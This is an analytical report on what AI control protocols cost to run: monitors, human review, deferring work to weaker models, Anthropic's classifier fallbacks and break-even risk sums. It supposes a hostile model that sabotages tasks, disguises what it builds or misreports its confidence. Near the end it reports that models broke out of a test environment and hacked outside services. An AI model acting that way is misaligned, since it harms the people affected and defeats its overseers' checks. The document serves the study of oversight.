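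The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which suggests that the lighter review did not let through many more obvious mistakes. But people reverse a change only after noticing a problem with it, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. These figures also would not reveal a hidden optimizer that did its official job well.

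The effect on delay is less clear. At this company, the average review time for a developer's changes rose by roughly 12% after that developer started using AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. If every round took the same time, a 20-minute review would take a little over 22 minutes, and the illustrative bill would rise from $33,300 to about $37,300. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that changes from all five agents it covers were merged faster on average than human ones, although four of the five drew more comments. It suggests that developers may give the fastest agent simpler, better-defined tasks, so these averages do not show that AI-written code is quicker to check.

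Review also limits how much of the capable model's speed reaches customers. In a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks at later stages, including review. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. In a preliminary paper, they also found faster coding with no apparent loss of quality, while business results have yet to catch up, according to Jellyfish, which supplied the data and sells software for measuring engineering work. Human bottlenecks of this kind shrink the capability gap and add to the cost of review.

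Alarms in a real deployment can be much rarer than in the illustrative one, which had one flag per 100 tasks. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months across tens of millions of agent runs, or at most about one per 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests, and the monitor raised none at the highest severity in real use. At one alert per 10,000 runs, reviewing the alerts from 100,000 tasks would cost about $330. A developer cannot simply adopt the lower rate, though, because a strict threshold produces few alerts whether or not the monitor catches the harm.

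### Queues and idle time

The $33,300 covers only the time people spend on reviews, so it applies only if they can do other useful work when there are no flags. If the developer has to employ people just for this job, two full-time reviewers could handle only 960 of the 1,008 flags that arrive each month, and the backlog would grow by 48 a month. Three reviewers would keep up, but at $100 an hour they would cost $48,000 a month and be idle almost a third of the time.

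Some idle time is necessary if flagged tasks are not to wait for hours. In the simplest queueing model, flags arrive at random, review times vary at random, and one reviewer handles them in order. If a review takes s minutes on average and the reviewer is busy for a share u of the time, a flagged task is held up for an average of

s / (1 − u)

minutes, including the review itself. A 20-minute review therefore means a 40-minute delay when the reviewer is busy half the time, 200 minutes at 90%, and 400 minutes at 95%. Having several reviewers share a queue shortens the wait, but the same steep rise occurs as they approach full capacity.

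The overnight jobs in the illustrative deployment can wait until morning, but in other deployments the delay could cost more than the review. If 1,000 harmless tasks were flagged each month and each kept a $60-an-hour employee waiting for 200 minutes, the lost time would be worth $200,000 a month. The developer could let harmless-looking steps continue during the review or give the flagged task to another model, but both options have drawbacks.

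### How reliable the reviewers are

The figures so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful tasks they see, they catch an average of 6.4 of the 8 flagged, and the protocol stops 64% of harmful tasks instead of 80%. A second, independent review of every flagged task would raise the share they recognise to 96%, but would double the cost of review to about $66,700. If reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of the 1,000 harmless flagged tasks, the developer loses 50 tasks worth $50 each, or $2,500 a month.

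The assumed accuracy of reviewers can also change how many cases people need to see. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. An agent reads a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and its answer is either accepted or sent to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. But to qualify for the same target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, probably because Sonnet 5's wrong answers were easier to identify.

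A simplified calculation shows where reviewer accuracy comes in. Let A be the agent's accuracy on all cases, a its accuracy on the cases sent to people, h the reviewers' accuracy on those cases, and Y the target. The share of cases that people must review is

r = (Y − A) / (h − a).

Suppose the agent's accuracy (A) is 72.5%, the target (Y) is 76%, and the agent gets half of the reviewed cases right. Perfect reviewers would need to see 7% of cases. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would need to see about 12%, and those who are right 60% of the time would need to see 35%. If reviewers are no better than the agent on these cases, no amount of review reaches the target. The example uses invented numbers and leaves out the margin that a statistical test requires, but it shows that slightly overestimating reviewers' skill can lead to greatly underestimating the cost of review.

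Reviewing a monitor's flags is especially likely to dull people's attention, because so few flagged tasks are harmful. In the illustrative deployment, only one in 126 would be, so a reviewer who checked three an hour would see a harmful task every 42 hours, or about once a week. Someone who cleared every task without reading it would be right 99.2% of the time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) presents evidence that reviewers become less careful with AI-written code. It follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. Reviews also took about 3.5 times as long to arrive, which fits a growing workload better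 than more careful reading. Part of the rise in approvals could be justified if the reviewers had learned which agents to trust or had become better at instructing them.

A developer can measure reviewer error directly by planting known harmful tasks among the flagged ones. Planting fifty a month would add about $1,700 to the illustrative bill. Reviewers would also see realistic harmful cases more often, which might help them stay alert. But the planted tasks have to resemble what a capable hostile model would produce, or the measured accuracy will be too high.

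### Whether AI can replace the reviewers

Some researchers think companies should stop relying on people for most review. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that AI agents can do everything human code review is meant to do, at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for feedback. An agent can read the whole file, its tests and its history at once, and check every change at any hour. Monperrus also argues that human review of AI-written code gives false assurance, because people approve plausible code when checking it properly would take too long.

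The study by He and colleagues supports part of this argument, since automated review expanded greatly without a rise in reversed changes. Automated review is also common elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines projects that receive both human-written and AI-written changes. About 71% of the AI-written changes had a recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed 57.6% of those, people and agents together 34.3%, and people alone 8.1%. Only about 30% of all AI-written changes therefore had a recorded human review, although maintainers may have read others without commenting.

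Monperrus offers no new data. Much of the evidence shows that agents can fix known problems in existing software, which is a different skill from noticing that working code has a hidden purpose. Monperrus accepts that models from the same family may share blind spots, and suggests requiring several different models to agree. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally responsible. A task that a monitor has flagged as possible sabotage would presumably count as high-risk, so even on this view people would still do much of the review in a control protocol.

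Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that human oversight of AI agents often works badly, but draw nearly the opposite conclusion. People stop paying attention to constant requests for approval, and they tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Agents also produce more material than anyone can follow. Over time, people who leave the work to AI lose the skills they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as the machine improves, so they are least prepared when it fails.

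Mitchell and colleagues propose making oversight easier to do well through deliberate pauses, interfaces that help people understand what an agent has done, rotation between duties, and practice at the underlying work. These all take time that the 20-minute review does not include. If reviewers spent one day in five on ordinary engineering to maintain their skills, and that work had no other value, each review would cost a quarter more and the monthly bill would rise to about $41,700. Their paper is also a position paper and does not show how far these measures would restore reviewers' accuracy.

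AI review that is good enough for ordinary bugs may not be good enough for a control protocol. If the reviewer is another copy of the capable model, the developer is trusting a possibly hostile model to report on itself. If it is a weaker trusted model, it is in effect a second monitor, with its own false positives and blind spots. Human reviewers also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make them for the same reasons as the models.

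A trusted model can still reduce the number of flags people have to read. Suppose it checks the 1,008 flags in the illustrative deployment, passes 90% of the harmful tasks on to people and clears 95% of the harmless ones. People would then review about 57 tasks a month for $1,900 instead of $33,300. But the share of harmful tasks that reach a person would fall from 80% to 72%, so the saving would come partly from accepting more risk.

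The developer could instead use the trusted model to improve safety for the same amount of human work. With the loosest threshold in the table, the monitor catches all 10 harmful tasks and flags 20,000 harmless ones. If the trusted model again clears 95% of the harmless flags and keeps 90% of the harmful ones, people would review about 1,000 tasks and see 9 harmful ones, one more than before. But if the model recognised only half of the harmful tasks, people would see 5, and the developer would have been better off without it. The share of harmful tasks a model recognises is hard to measure in real use. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI cannot yet say with confidence how much misbehaviour its monitor misses in everyday work.

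## Giving flagged work to a weaker model

A control protocol can give a suspicious task to a weaker model instead of holding it for a reviewer. This is quick and needs no skilled staff, but the weaker model will fail at some tasks that the capable one would have completed.

### The price of a deferred task

Let D be the number of deferred tasks, p_C and p_W the success rates of the capable and the weaker model on those tasks, and v the value of a completed task. Deferral then costs

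D × (p_C − p_W) × v.

The protocol in the illustrative deployment defers 4,000 tasks a month to the weaker model, in addition to the roughly 1,000 it sends to reviewers. Most of the deferred tasks are ones the capable model isn't allowed to do, such as changes to machine-learning code. At the average difference of 30 percentage points and $50 a task, deferral costs 4,000 × 0.30 × $50, or $60,000 a month. That is 60 cents for each task submitted, which is more than the monitor (20 cents) and the reviews (33 cents) combined, but only about 4.4% of the capability gap.

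The $60,000 figure leaves out changes in running costs, which would alter it slightly. If a task is deferred before the capable model starts, running it costs $0.50 instead of $2, which would save $6,000 a month. If the capable model has already finished, the developer pays for both attempts, which would add $2,000 a month.

Deferring a random 4% of tasks gives up 4% of the capable model's extra successes, and 4% of $1.5 million is again $60,000. Deferring every task is the same as using the weaker model alone. A protocol that defers some tasks therefore falls between the developer's two options, and the developer can adjust how many tasks to defer, a few at a time.

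Deferral is also a cheap way to handle a false alarm. For an average harmless task, it costs 0.3 × $50, or $15, while a human review costs about $33 and a refusal costs 0.8 × $50, or $40. Review becomes cheaper than deferral only when a completed task is worth more than about $111. But a review can also reveal that the model attempted something harmful. A developer who deferred every flagged task without review would save about $18,000 a month, but might never learn that 8 of those tasks involved real attempts at harm.

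### Why the average difference misleads

The 30-point difference is an average over all 100,000 tasks, but the tasks a protocol defers are not a random sample. On an average task, the capable model's odds of success are 4 to 1 and the weaker model's are 1 to 1. The table shows how much 4,000 deferrals would reduce usefulness if the capable model's odds were always four times the weaker model's.

| Deferred tasks (illustrative) | Weaker model succeeds | Capable model succeeds | Difference | Monthly cost |
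|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 points | $7,400 |
| Average | 50% | 80% | 30 points | $60,000 |
| Somewhat hard | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3 points | $66,700 |
| Very hard | 5% | 17.4% | 12.4 points | $24,800 |

The difference is small for the easiest tasks, which both models complete, and for the hardest, which both fail. Real tasks may not follow this pattern, since a weaker model may be unable to do a long project that the capable one usually completes. If the capable model completed 70% of the deferred tasks and the weaker one none, the cost would be $140,000. A developer worried about optimizers would withhold jobs such as designing a training run. These jobs are often long and difficult, and hard tasks tend to be worth more than $50, so $60,000 may well be too low for that developer.

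Another mistake is to compare success on the tasks that the capable model kept with success on the tasks it lost, because the two sets of tasks differ. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs for AI agents. On tasks that its safeguards diverted to the older Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, which is 5.2 points lower. But Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, so it was 7 points behind on identical work. If Fable 5 had kept that lead on the diverted tasks, it would have passed 24.6% of them, but its actual pass rate is unknown because the safeguards kept it from doing those tasks alone.

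A developer can find out by running both models on a sample of deferred tasks in a sealed test environment and discarding the capable model's output. If, in a sample of 200, the capable model alone succeeds on 35% of tasks and the weaker model alone on 5%, the estimated difference in success rates is 30 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. For 4,000 deferred tasks, the monthly cost would then be roughly $45,000 to $75,000, which is precise enough for a comparison where the gap is $1.35 million.

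### How to choose which tasks to defer

Engineers already divide work between models, mostly to save money. In a model cascade, a cheap model tries every task, a program scores its answers, and only the tasks with low-scoring answers go to an expensive model. FrugalGPT, a system that Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou of Stanford University described in 2023, matched the best single model on some sets of questions at up to 98% lower cost.

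The possible saving is much smaller in the illustrative deployment, because running the models is cheap compared with the value of the work. With a perfect scorer, the weaker model would attempt every task at $0.50 each and pass the half it failed to the capable model, so the average cost would be $0.50 + 0.5 × $2, or $1.50. The developer would save $50,000 a month and still complete at least 80% of the tasks. The capable model would also handle only half of the tasks, so it would have fewer chances to do harm if it were hostile.

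Scorers make mistakes, though. If the scorer accepted a tenth of the weaker model's failures, 5,000 bad answers would go out each month. If the capable model can do everything the weaker one can, it would have completed 60% of those tasks. The developer would save $60,000 in running costs but lose completed work worth $150,000.

Published savings from cascades also do not apply to control protocols, because a cascade sends hard tasks to the stronger model, while a control protocol sends sensitive tasks to the weaker one even when those tasks are hard.

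Research on learning to defer is closer to the developer's problem. Researchers train a router to choose, for each case, between a model and another decision-maker, often a human expert. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 that the most accurate rule defers whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the model, which requires an estimate for both. Many cascades defer based only on the first model's confidence, and Wittawat Jitkrittum and colleagues found in 2023 that this can fail when the second model is good at only some kinds of task. A protocol that defers on suspicion alone has the same weakness, because it doesn't account for how badly the weaker model will do.

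A better rule for a control protocol counts both the risk removed and the value lost. Let r be the reduction in the chance of serious harm from deferring a task. The developer ranks tasks by

r / ((p_C − p_W) × v)

and defers those with the highest values until the deployment meets its safety target.

In a hypothetical example, 2,000 tasks involve training code. On each, a hostile model would have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing serious harm, and deferring to the weaker model loses $20. Deferring all of them costs $40,000 and prevents an expected 0.02 serious harms. Another 10,000 tasks involve ordinary web pages, with a 1-in-10-million chance of serious harm and a loss of $5 each. Deferring all of these costs $50,000 and prevents an expected 0.001 serious harms. A dollar spent on deferring the training-code tasks therefore reduces the risk 25 times as much as a dollar spent on deferring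 the web-page tasks.

Nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately, but an estimate off by a factor of five would still rank these two groups correctly. The router should not rely on the capable model's own reports of how confident it is or how risky a task looks, since a hostile model could misreport both.

### Claude Fable 5 as a working example

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has the best-documented system of this kind in public use. Classifiers check each request for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). At launch, when a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5 and the user saw a notice.

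Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the rest, it considered Fable 5's performance effectively the same as that of Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the model. In Anthropic's system card, Fable 5's scores are broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5 where the classifiers don't fire, and similar to those of Opus 4.8 where they do.

The illustrative deployment's 4% is close to Anthropic's figure, but one is a share of tasks and the other a share of sessions. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a conversation stays with Opus after a switch until the user changes it back. Even then, the original request may set off the classifier again if it is still part of the conversation. Suppose each request in a 20-request conversation has an independent 1% chance of causing a fallback,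 and Opus answers everything from that point on. Opus would then answer about 10% of all requests. The classifiers also check files, search results and other material the user did not type, so an agent that reads a lot has more chances to set one off.

Fallback rates also differ widely between users, which an average across all users hides. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could lose Fable 5 almost entirely while a novelist never noticed the classifiers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers found rates that varied just as widely. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a combined index of ten tests, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate on Agents' Last Exam was about 35%. Another testing firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity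 questions.

Even so, Fable 5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index with the fallback answers included, 3.5% ahead of Opus 4.8. Handing 8% of tasks to Opus removed 8% of Fable's lead if that lead was equally large on every kind of task, and more if it was larger on science than elsewhere.

### A fallback compared with a refusal

Vals AI's results show how much usefulness a fallback can preserve. It scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once counting them all as failures. The overall score was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% with the fallback to 55.56% without it, so Opus was answering many of the blocked questions correctly. In the illustrative deployment, refusing the 4,000 deferred tasks would cost $160,000 a month instead of $60,000.

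Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API get a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that no setting covers a whole account, so every request must include the fallback, including those from retry buttons and from each agent in a group. If the developer in the illustrative deployment forgot it for a tenth of the deferred tasks, 400 tasks would be refused, costing an extra $10,000 a month.

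The weaker model also has to read the conversation so far. This would normally cost 1.25 or 2 times the basic input price, because the model has none of the text in its cache. Bricken and colleagues explain that Anthropic charged only 10% of the basic price for a fallback, and nothing for the input of a request that its classifiers blocked before any output. By September 2026, Anthropic's help page listed charges for such requests if a biology, distillation or AI development classifier blocked them. Anthropic said this was to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives were rarest in these categories. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of new text would cost $1 before Opus produced any output.

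### Harmless requests and the changes after launch

Users immediately complained that harmless requests were being flagged. The day after the launch, a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model, although the same question soon worked normally. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had acknowledged in its launch announcement that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests.

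Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin costs less with fallbacks than with refusals. At the illustrative prices, each unnecessary fallback costs $15 and each unnecessary refusal costs $40, so the same budget covers more than twice as many false alarms with fallbacks.

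The margin then grew in one area. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but its announcement gives no figure for the increase. In the illustrative deployment, each additional percentage point of deferred tasks would cost $15,000 a month at the average difference.

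In biology, by contrast, an August update reduced fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had blocked biology broadly at launch because developing a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. For the update, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. The main gains were in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

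Cutting fallbacks by 85% may therefore reduce their cost by much less. For example, 1,000 biology fallbacks might include 850 everyday questions with a 3-point difference between the models and 150 research tasks with a 40-point difference. At $50 a task, the lost work would be worth $1,275 for the everyday questions and $3,000 for the research tasks. Removing all 850 everyday fallbacks would reduce the total loss by only about 30%.

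In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the cyber safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to search for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much the classifiers improved at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

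The same announcement allows a rare direct comparison, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. Fable 5.1 therefore kept about 92% of Mythos 5.1's score (55.8/60.9), above the break-even point against Opus 5 of about 86% (52.3/60.9). Counting success alone, Fable 5.1 was still the better choice, but with its stricter safeguards it lost 5.1 of the 8.6 points that separated Mythos 5.1 from Opus 5. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test, and the result might be quite different on tasks that look less like hacking.

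### Misuse by users and hostility in the model

These safeguards target misuse by users, so they show how much usefulness deferral loses but not how well it protects against a hostile model. Fable 5 does the work itself in more than 95% of sessions, and a hostile model could sabotage any of them even if the user asked for nothing dangerous.

The two problems also call for different exemptions. Anthropic can give a vetted biologist access to Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, which restores most of the usefulness lost to deferral for the people it affects most. That makes sense when the danger is the user, but vetting the user does not help when the danger is the model, so the developer has to keep deferring.

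The choice of fallback model also depends on the threat. Against misuse, deferral reduces risk only if the weaker model is worse at the harmful task. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in the Amazon report. An attacker could therefore have gotten the same help from a weaker model, so sending that request to Opus 4.8 did not reduce the risk. Against a hostile model, deferral could reduce risk even if the two models were equally skilled, as long as the developer trusted the fallback. Opus 4.8 did not have to meet that condition to serve as Fable 5's fallback.

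### Restricting only AI development

Another classifier in the Fable 5 system is closely related to the worry about optimizers. It flags frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large language models or designing the chips they run on. A developer could adopt this approach as a third option, deploying a generally capable model but giving AI development work to a weaker one.

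The cost appears to be tiny. Goldman reports Anthropic's estimate that the original restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 30 tasks a month in the illustrative deployment. At a 30-point difference, giving those tasks to the weaker model would cost $450, and even refusing them all would cost only $1,200, compared with $1.35 million for using the weaker model everywhere. The restriction also avoids Yudkowsky's objection that an AI too weak to be dangerous is too weak to be useful, because the model stays strong at everything else.

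But Anthropic's version would not be enough for a developer who fears that an AI will build a dangerous optimizer. According to Anthropic's system card, its purpose is to avoid helping other companies build powerful AI without adequate safeguards. The classifier targets only frontier work and should not affect most AI research, so a user can still get help with a small training program or a search procedure. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, is also strong. It speeds up training code far more than a skilled researcher does in a day. A developer who wanted a fallback too weak to improve the training of a real model would need a much older one.

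A topic restriction also works better for requests for AI development than for optimizers that the model builds without being asked. A request for a better delivery schedule looks innocent even if the model responds by training a powerful new system. The developer would therefore have to check the model's actions and code as well as the user's request, and a hostile model might disguise what it was building. The restriction could then be one rule in a control protocol that still uses the monitor and the reviewers.

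A stricter version that deferred every task involving writing search or training code would cost more. If such tasks made up 10% of the illustrative deployment, it would defer 10,000 a month. If the fallback model failed them all, the loss would be 10,000 × 0.8 × $50, or $400,000. That is about 30% of the capability gap, so this version could still be worth more than using a weak model for everything. At a company where most of the work is machine learning, however, the loss could approach the value of the whole deployment.

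### Hidden limits and the cost to researchers

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation for first planning to secretly weaken answers about frontier AI development. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time, because people can probe it to find its limits. It said a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. When it made the restriction visible, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It also told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version, so the visible one may affect more traffic.

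A hidden limit can be expensive even when it rarely applies, because users have to allow for it all the time. In the illustrative deployment, if staff spent an extra minute checking each of 5% of the tasks for deliberately weak answers, their time would cost $5,000 a month at $60 an hour, about 11 times the $450 in lost work. Experiments that compare AI models are especially vulnerable, because a hidden limit could change the results without any sign of a problem. With a visible fallback, researchers can at least discard the affected runs or count them separately.

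Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, welcomed Anthropic's decision to make the restriction visible but thought the company should drop this category of refusals entirely. Other objections in Goldman's article apply to any restriction on AI development, visible or not. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

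Anthropic's claim that the classifier is narrow partly addresses Neyshabur's complaint, because most medical research does not involve designing chips or training frontier models, but it doesn't address Howard's. His point is also a safety problem for a developer worried that the model itself might build an optimizer. The engineers with the most computing power work inside the company, so such a mistake would be most dangerous there, and an exemption for internal use would remove the restriction in that very place.

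Another model later got the same restriction. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 hands a small set of AI-development tasks to Opus 5, which has no such restriction. Upgrading the fallback model makes deferral cheaper. If its success rate on the 4,000 deferred tasks rose from 50% to 60%, the monthly cost would fall from $60,000 to $40,000. But a developer who chose the fallback model because it was too weak to build optimizers cannot keep upgrading it, so the cost of deferring this kind of work will tend to rise as the capable model improves.

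## Adding up the costs and finding when the weaker model wins

In the illustrative control protocol, monitors cost $20,000 a month, human review $33,300 and deferral $60,000, for a total of about $113,300, or $1.13 a task. Switching to the weaker model would cost $1.35 million a month, so the safeguards use up 8.4% of the capability gap. The capable model brings in about $3.69 million a month under safeguards, compared with $2.45 million for the weaker model. The protocol retains 97% of the capable model's usefulness, far above the break-even point of 64.5%.

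This lead of about $1.24 million a month depends on invented numbers, and it doesn't yet count any harm.

### How far each number can move

The table changes one number at a time, but the cost of deferral also changes when a success rate or the value of a task does, because it depends on both.

| Input | Illustrative value | The weaker model wins when the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of monitors per task | $0.20 | above $12.57 |
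| Share of tasks people review | 1% | above about 38% |
| Time per review | 20 minutes | above about 12.7 hours |
| Share of tasks deferred | 4% | above about 86% |
| Weaker model's success rate | 50% | above about 76% |
| Capable model's success rate | 80% | below about 54% |
| Value of a completed task | $50 | below about $7 |

Subtracting the $80,000 for monitors and deferral from the capability gap leaves at most $1.27 million for review. That pays for about 38,100 reviews a month, which is full-time work for 79 people. Few developers would plan to review that much, but the monitor in the earlier example, with independent errors at each of ten steps, would require it.

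The bottom three rows of the table have little to do with safeguards. If the weaker model can complete 76% of the tasks, or if a completed task is worth only $6, the developer should use the weaker model even though the protocol is cheap.

Changing one number at a time can also make the result look more robust than it is, because changes that wouldn't reverse it individually can reverse it together. Suppose the monitors cost twice as much, people review 5% of tasks, and the developer defers 10% of tasks to a weaker model that fails them all. The safeguards then cost $607,000 a month ($40,000 for monitoring, $167,000 for review and $400,000 for deferral), which is still less than the capability gap. But if the weaker model also completes 65% of all tasks instead of 50%, the gap shrinks to $600,000 and the weaker model wins narrowly.

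Doubling the illustrative deployment's monitoring cost from 10% to 20% is realistic. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Like Anthropic's latest filters, the system checks the model's activations first. At 20%, the deployment's safeguards would cost $133,300 a month, or 9.9% of the gap.

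OpenAI's system also needs staff on call for the most serious alerts. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of being paged. One reviewer on duty around the clock would cost the illustrative developer about $72,000 a month instead of $33,300. With the more expensive monitors, the total would be $172,000, or 12.7% of the gap.

### The break-even cost of a missed act

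The illustrative monitor flags 8 of the 10 harmful tasks each month. Suppose that reviewers stop all 8, that the other 2 get through, and that the weaker model causes no harm. Let m be the number of missed acts a month and H their average cost. With harm included, the break-even rule becomes

V_S − V_W > mH.

The left side is the capable model's lead, $1,236,700, so with two missed acts the break-even cost is about $618,000 per act. The capable model is still ahead by more than $1 million a month if a missed act costs $100,000 on average, but the weaker model is ahead by about $763,000 if it costs $1 million.

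The break-even cost falls if reviewers make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful tasks they see, an average of 3.6 acts get through, and the break-even cost is about $344,000 per act. It rises if the developer doubts that the model is hostile. If there is a 10% chance that the model is hostile and makes ten attempts a month, and it otherwise produces no harmful tasks, the expected number of missed acts is 0.2 and the break-even cost is about $6.2 million per act.

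It also depends on the monitor's threshold. At the loosest threshold in the earlier table of monitor settings, the monitor catches all 10 harmful tasks, and reviewing its false alarms costs $667,000 a month. The protocol then costs $747,000 in total, which leaves the capable model $603,000 ahead. A developer who expects each missed act to cost more than about $500,000 should try this setting before giving up the capable model. The setting requires 42 reviewers who recognise every harmful task. If they missed one in five, two acts would get through again and the break-even cost would be only about $300,000.

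### Why this sum cannot settle catastrophic cases

An average cost can be useful for deleted files or a leaked document, because such events happen often enough to measure and a company can usually recover from them. It is much less useful for rare disasters.

Suppose that one missed act in 10,000 causes $1 billion of damage and the rest cause none. The average damage per missed act is then $100,000, and the capable model wins easily. If the rate is one in 1,000, the average is $1 million and the weaker model wins. The developer misses 240 acts in ten years. The chance of avoiding a disaster in that time is about 98% at the lower rate and 79% at the higher one, so ten years without a disaster would barely help the developer tell which rate is right.

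The sum also treats harm as a monthly expense that the developer pays before carrying on. That makes no sense if a dangerous optimizer causes irreversible damage, because no later profit can make up for it. Even in smaller disasters, other people may bear much of the loss. A company worth $50 million that causes $1 billion of damage can lose at most $50 million. At one disaster per 1,000 missed acts, the company's expected loss is at most $50,000 per missed act, while the expected loss to everyone is $1 million. The company would then do better financially with the capable model, even though society would be better off with the weaker one.

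An alternative is to compare the options at equal risk, as before, and set a risk limit that they must all meet. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes roughly this approach. Its criteria for prioritizing severe risks include whether they are "instantaneous or irremediable", and AI self-improvement is one of the abilities it tracks. Once a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development. The framework avoids putting a price on catastrophe, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

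### What OpenAI's 2026 pauses cost

A control evaluation also leaves out the work a developer loses after a safeguard fails. OpenAI had to stop parts of its research twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* emphasises that the pause did not cover all research, all training or the company's products for customers.

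Early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities caused further delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on August 7 OpenAI stopped internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

To resume, OpenAI had to isolate risky work more strictly, test its defences and extend its monitoring. It had previously mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and left some training and other runs with tools unmonitored. The new rules required it to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI writes that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure.

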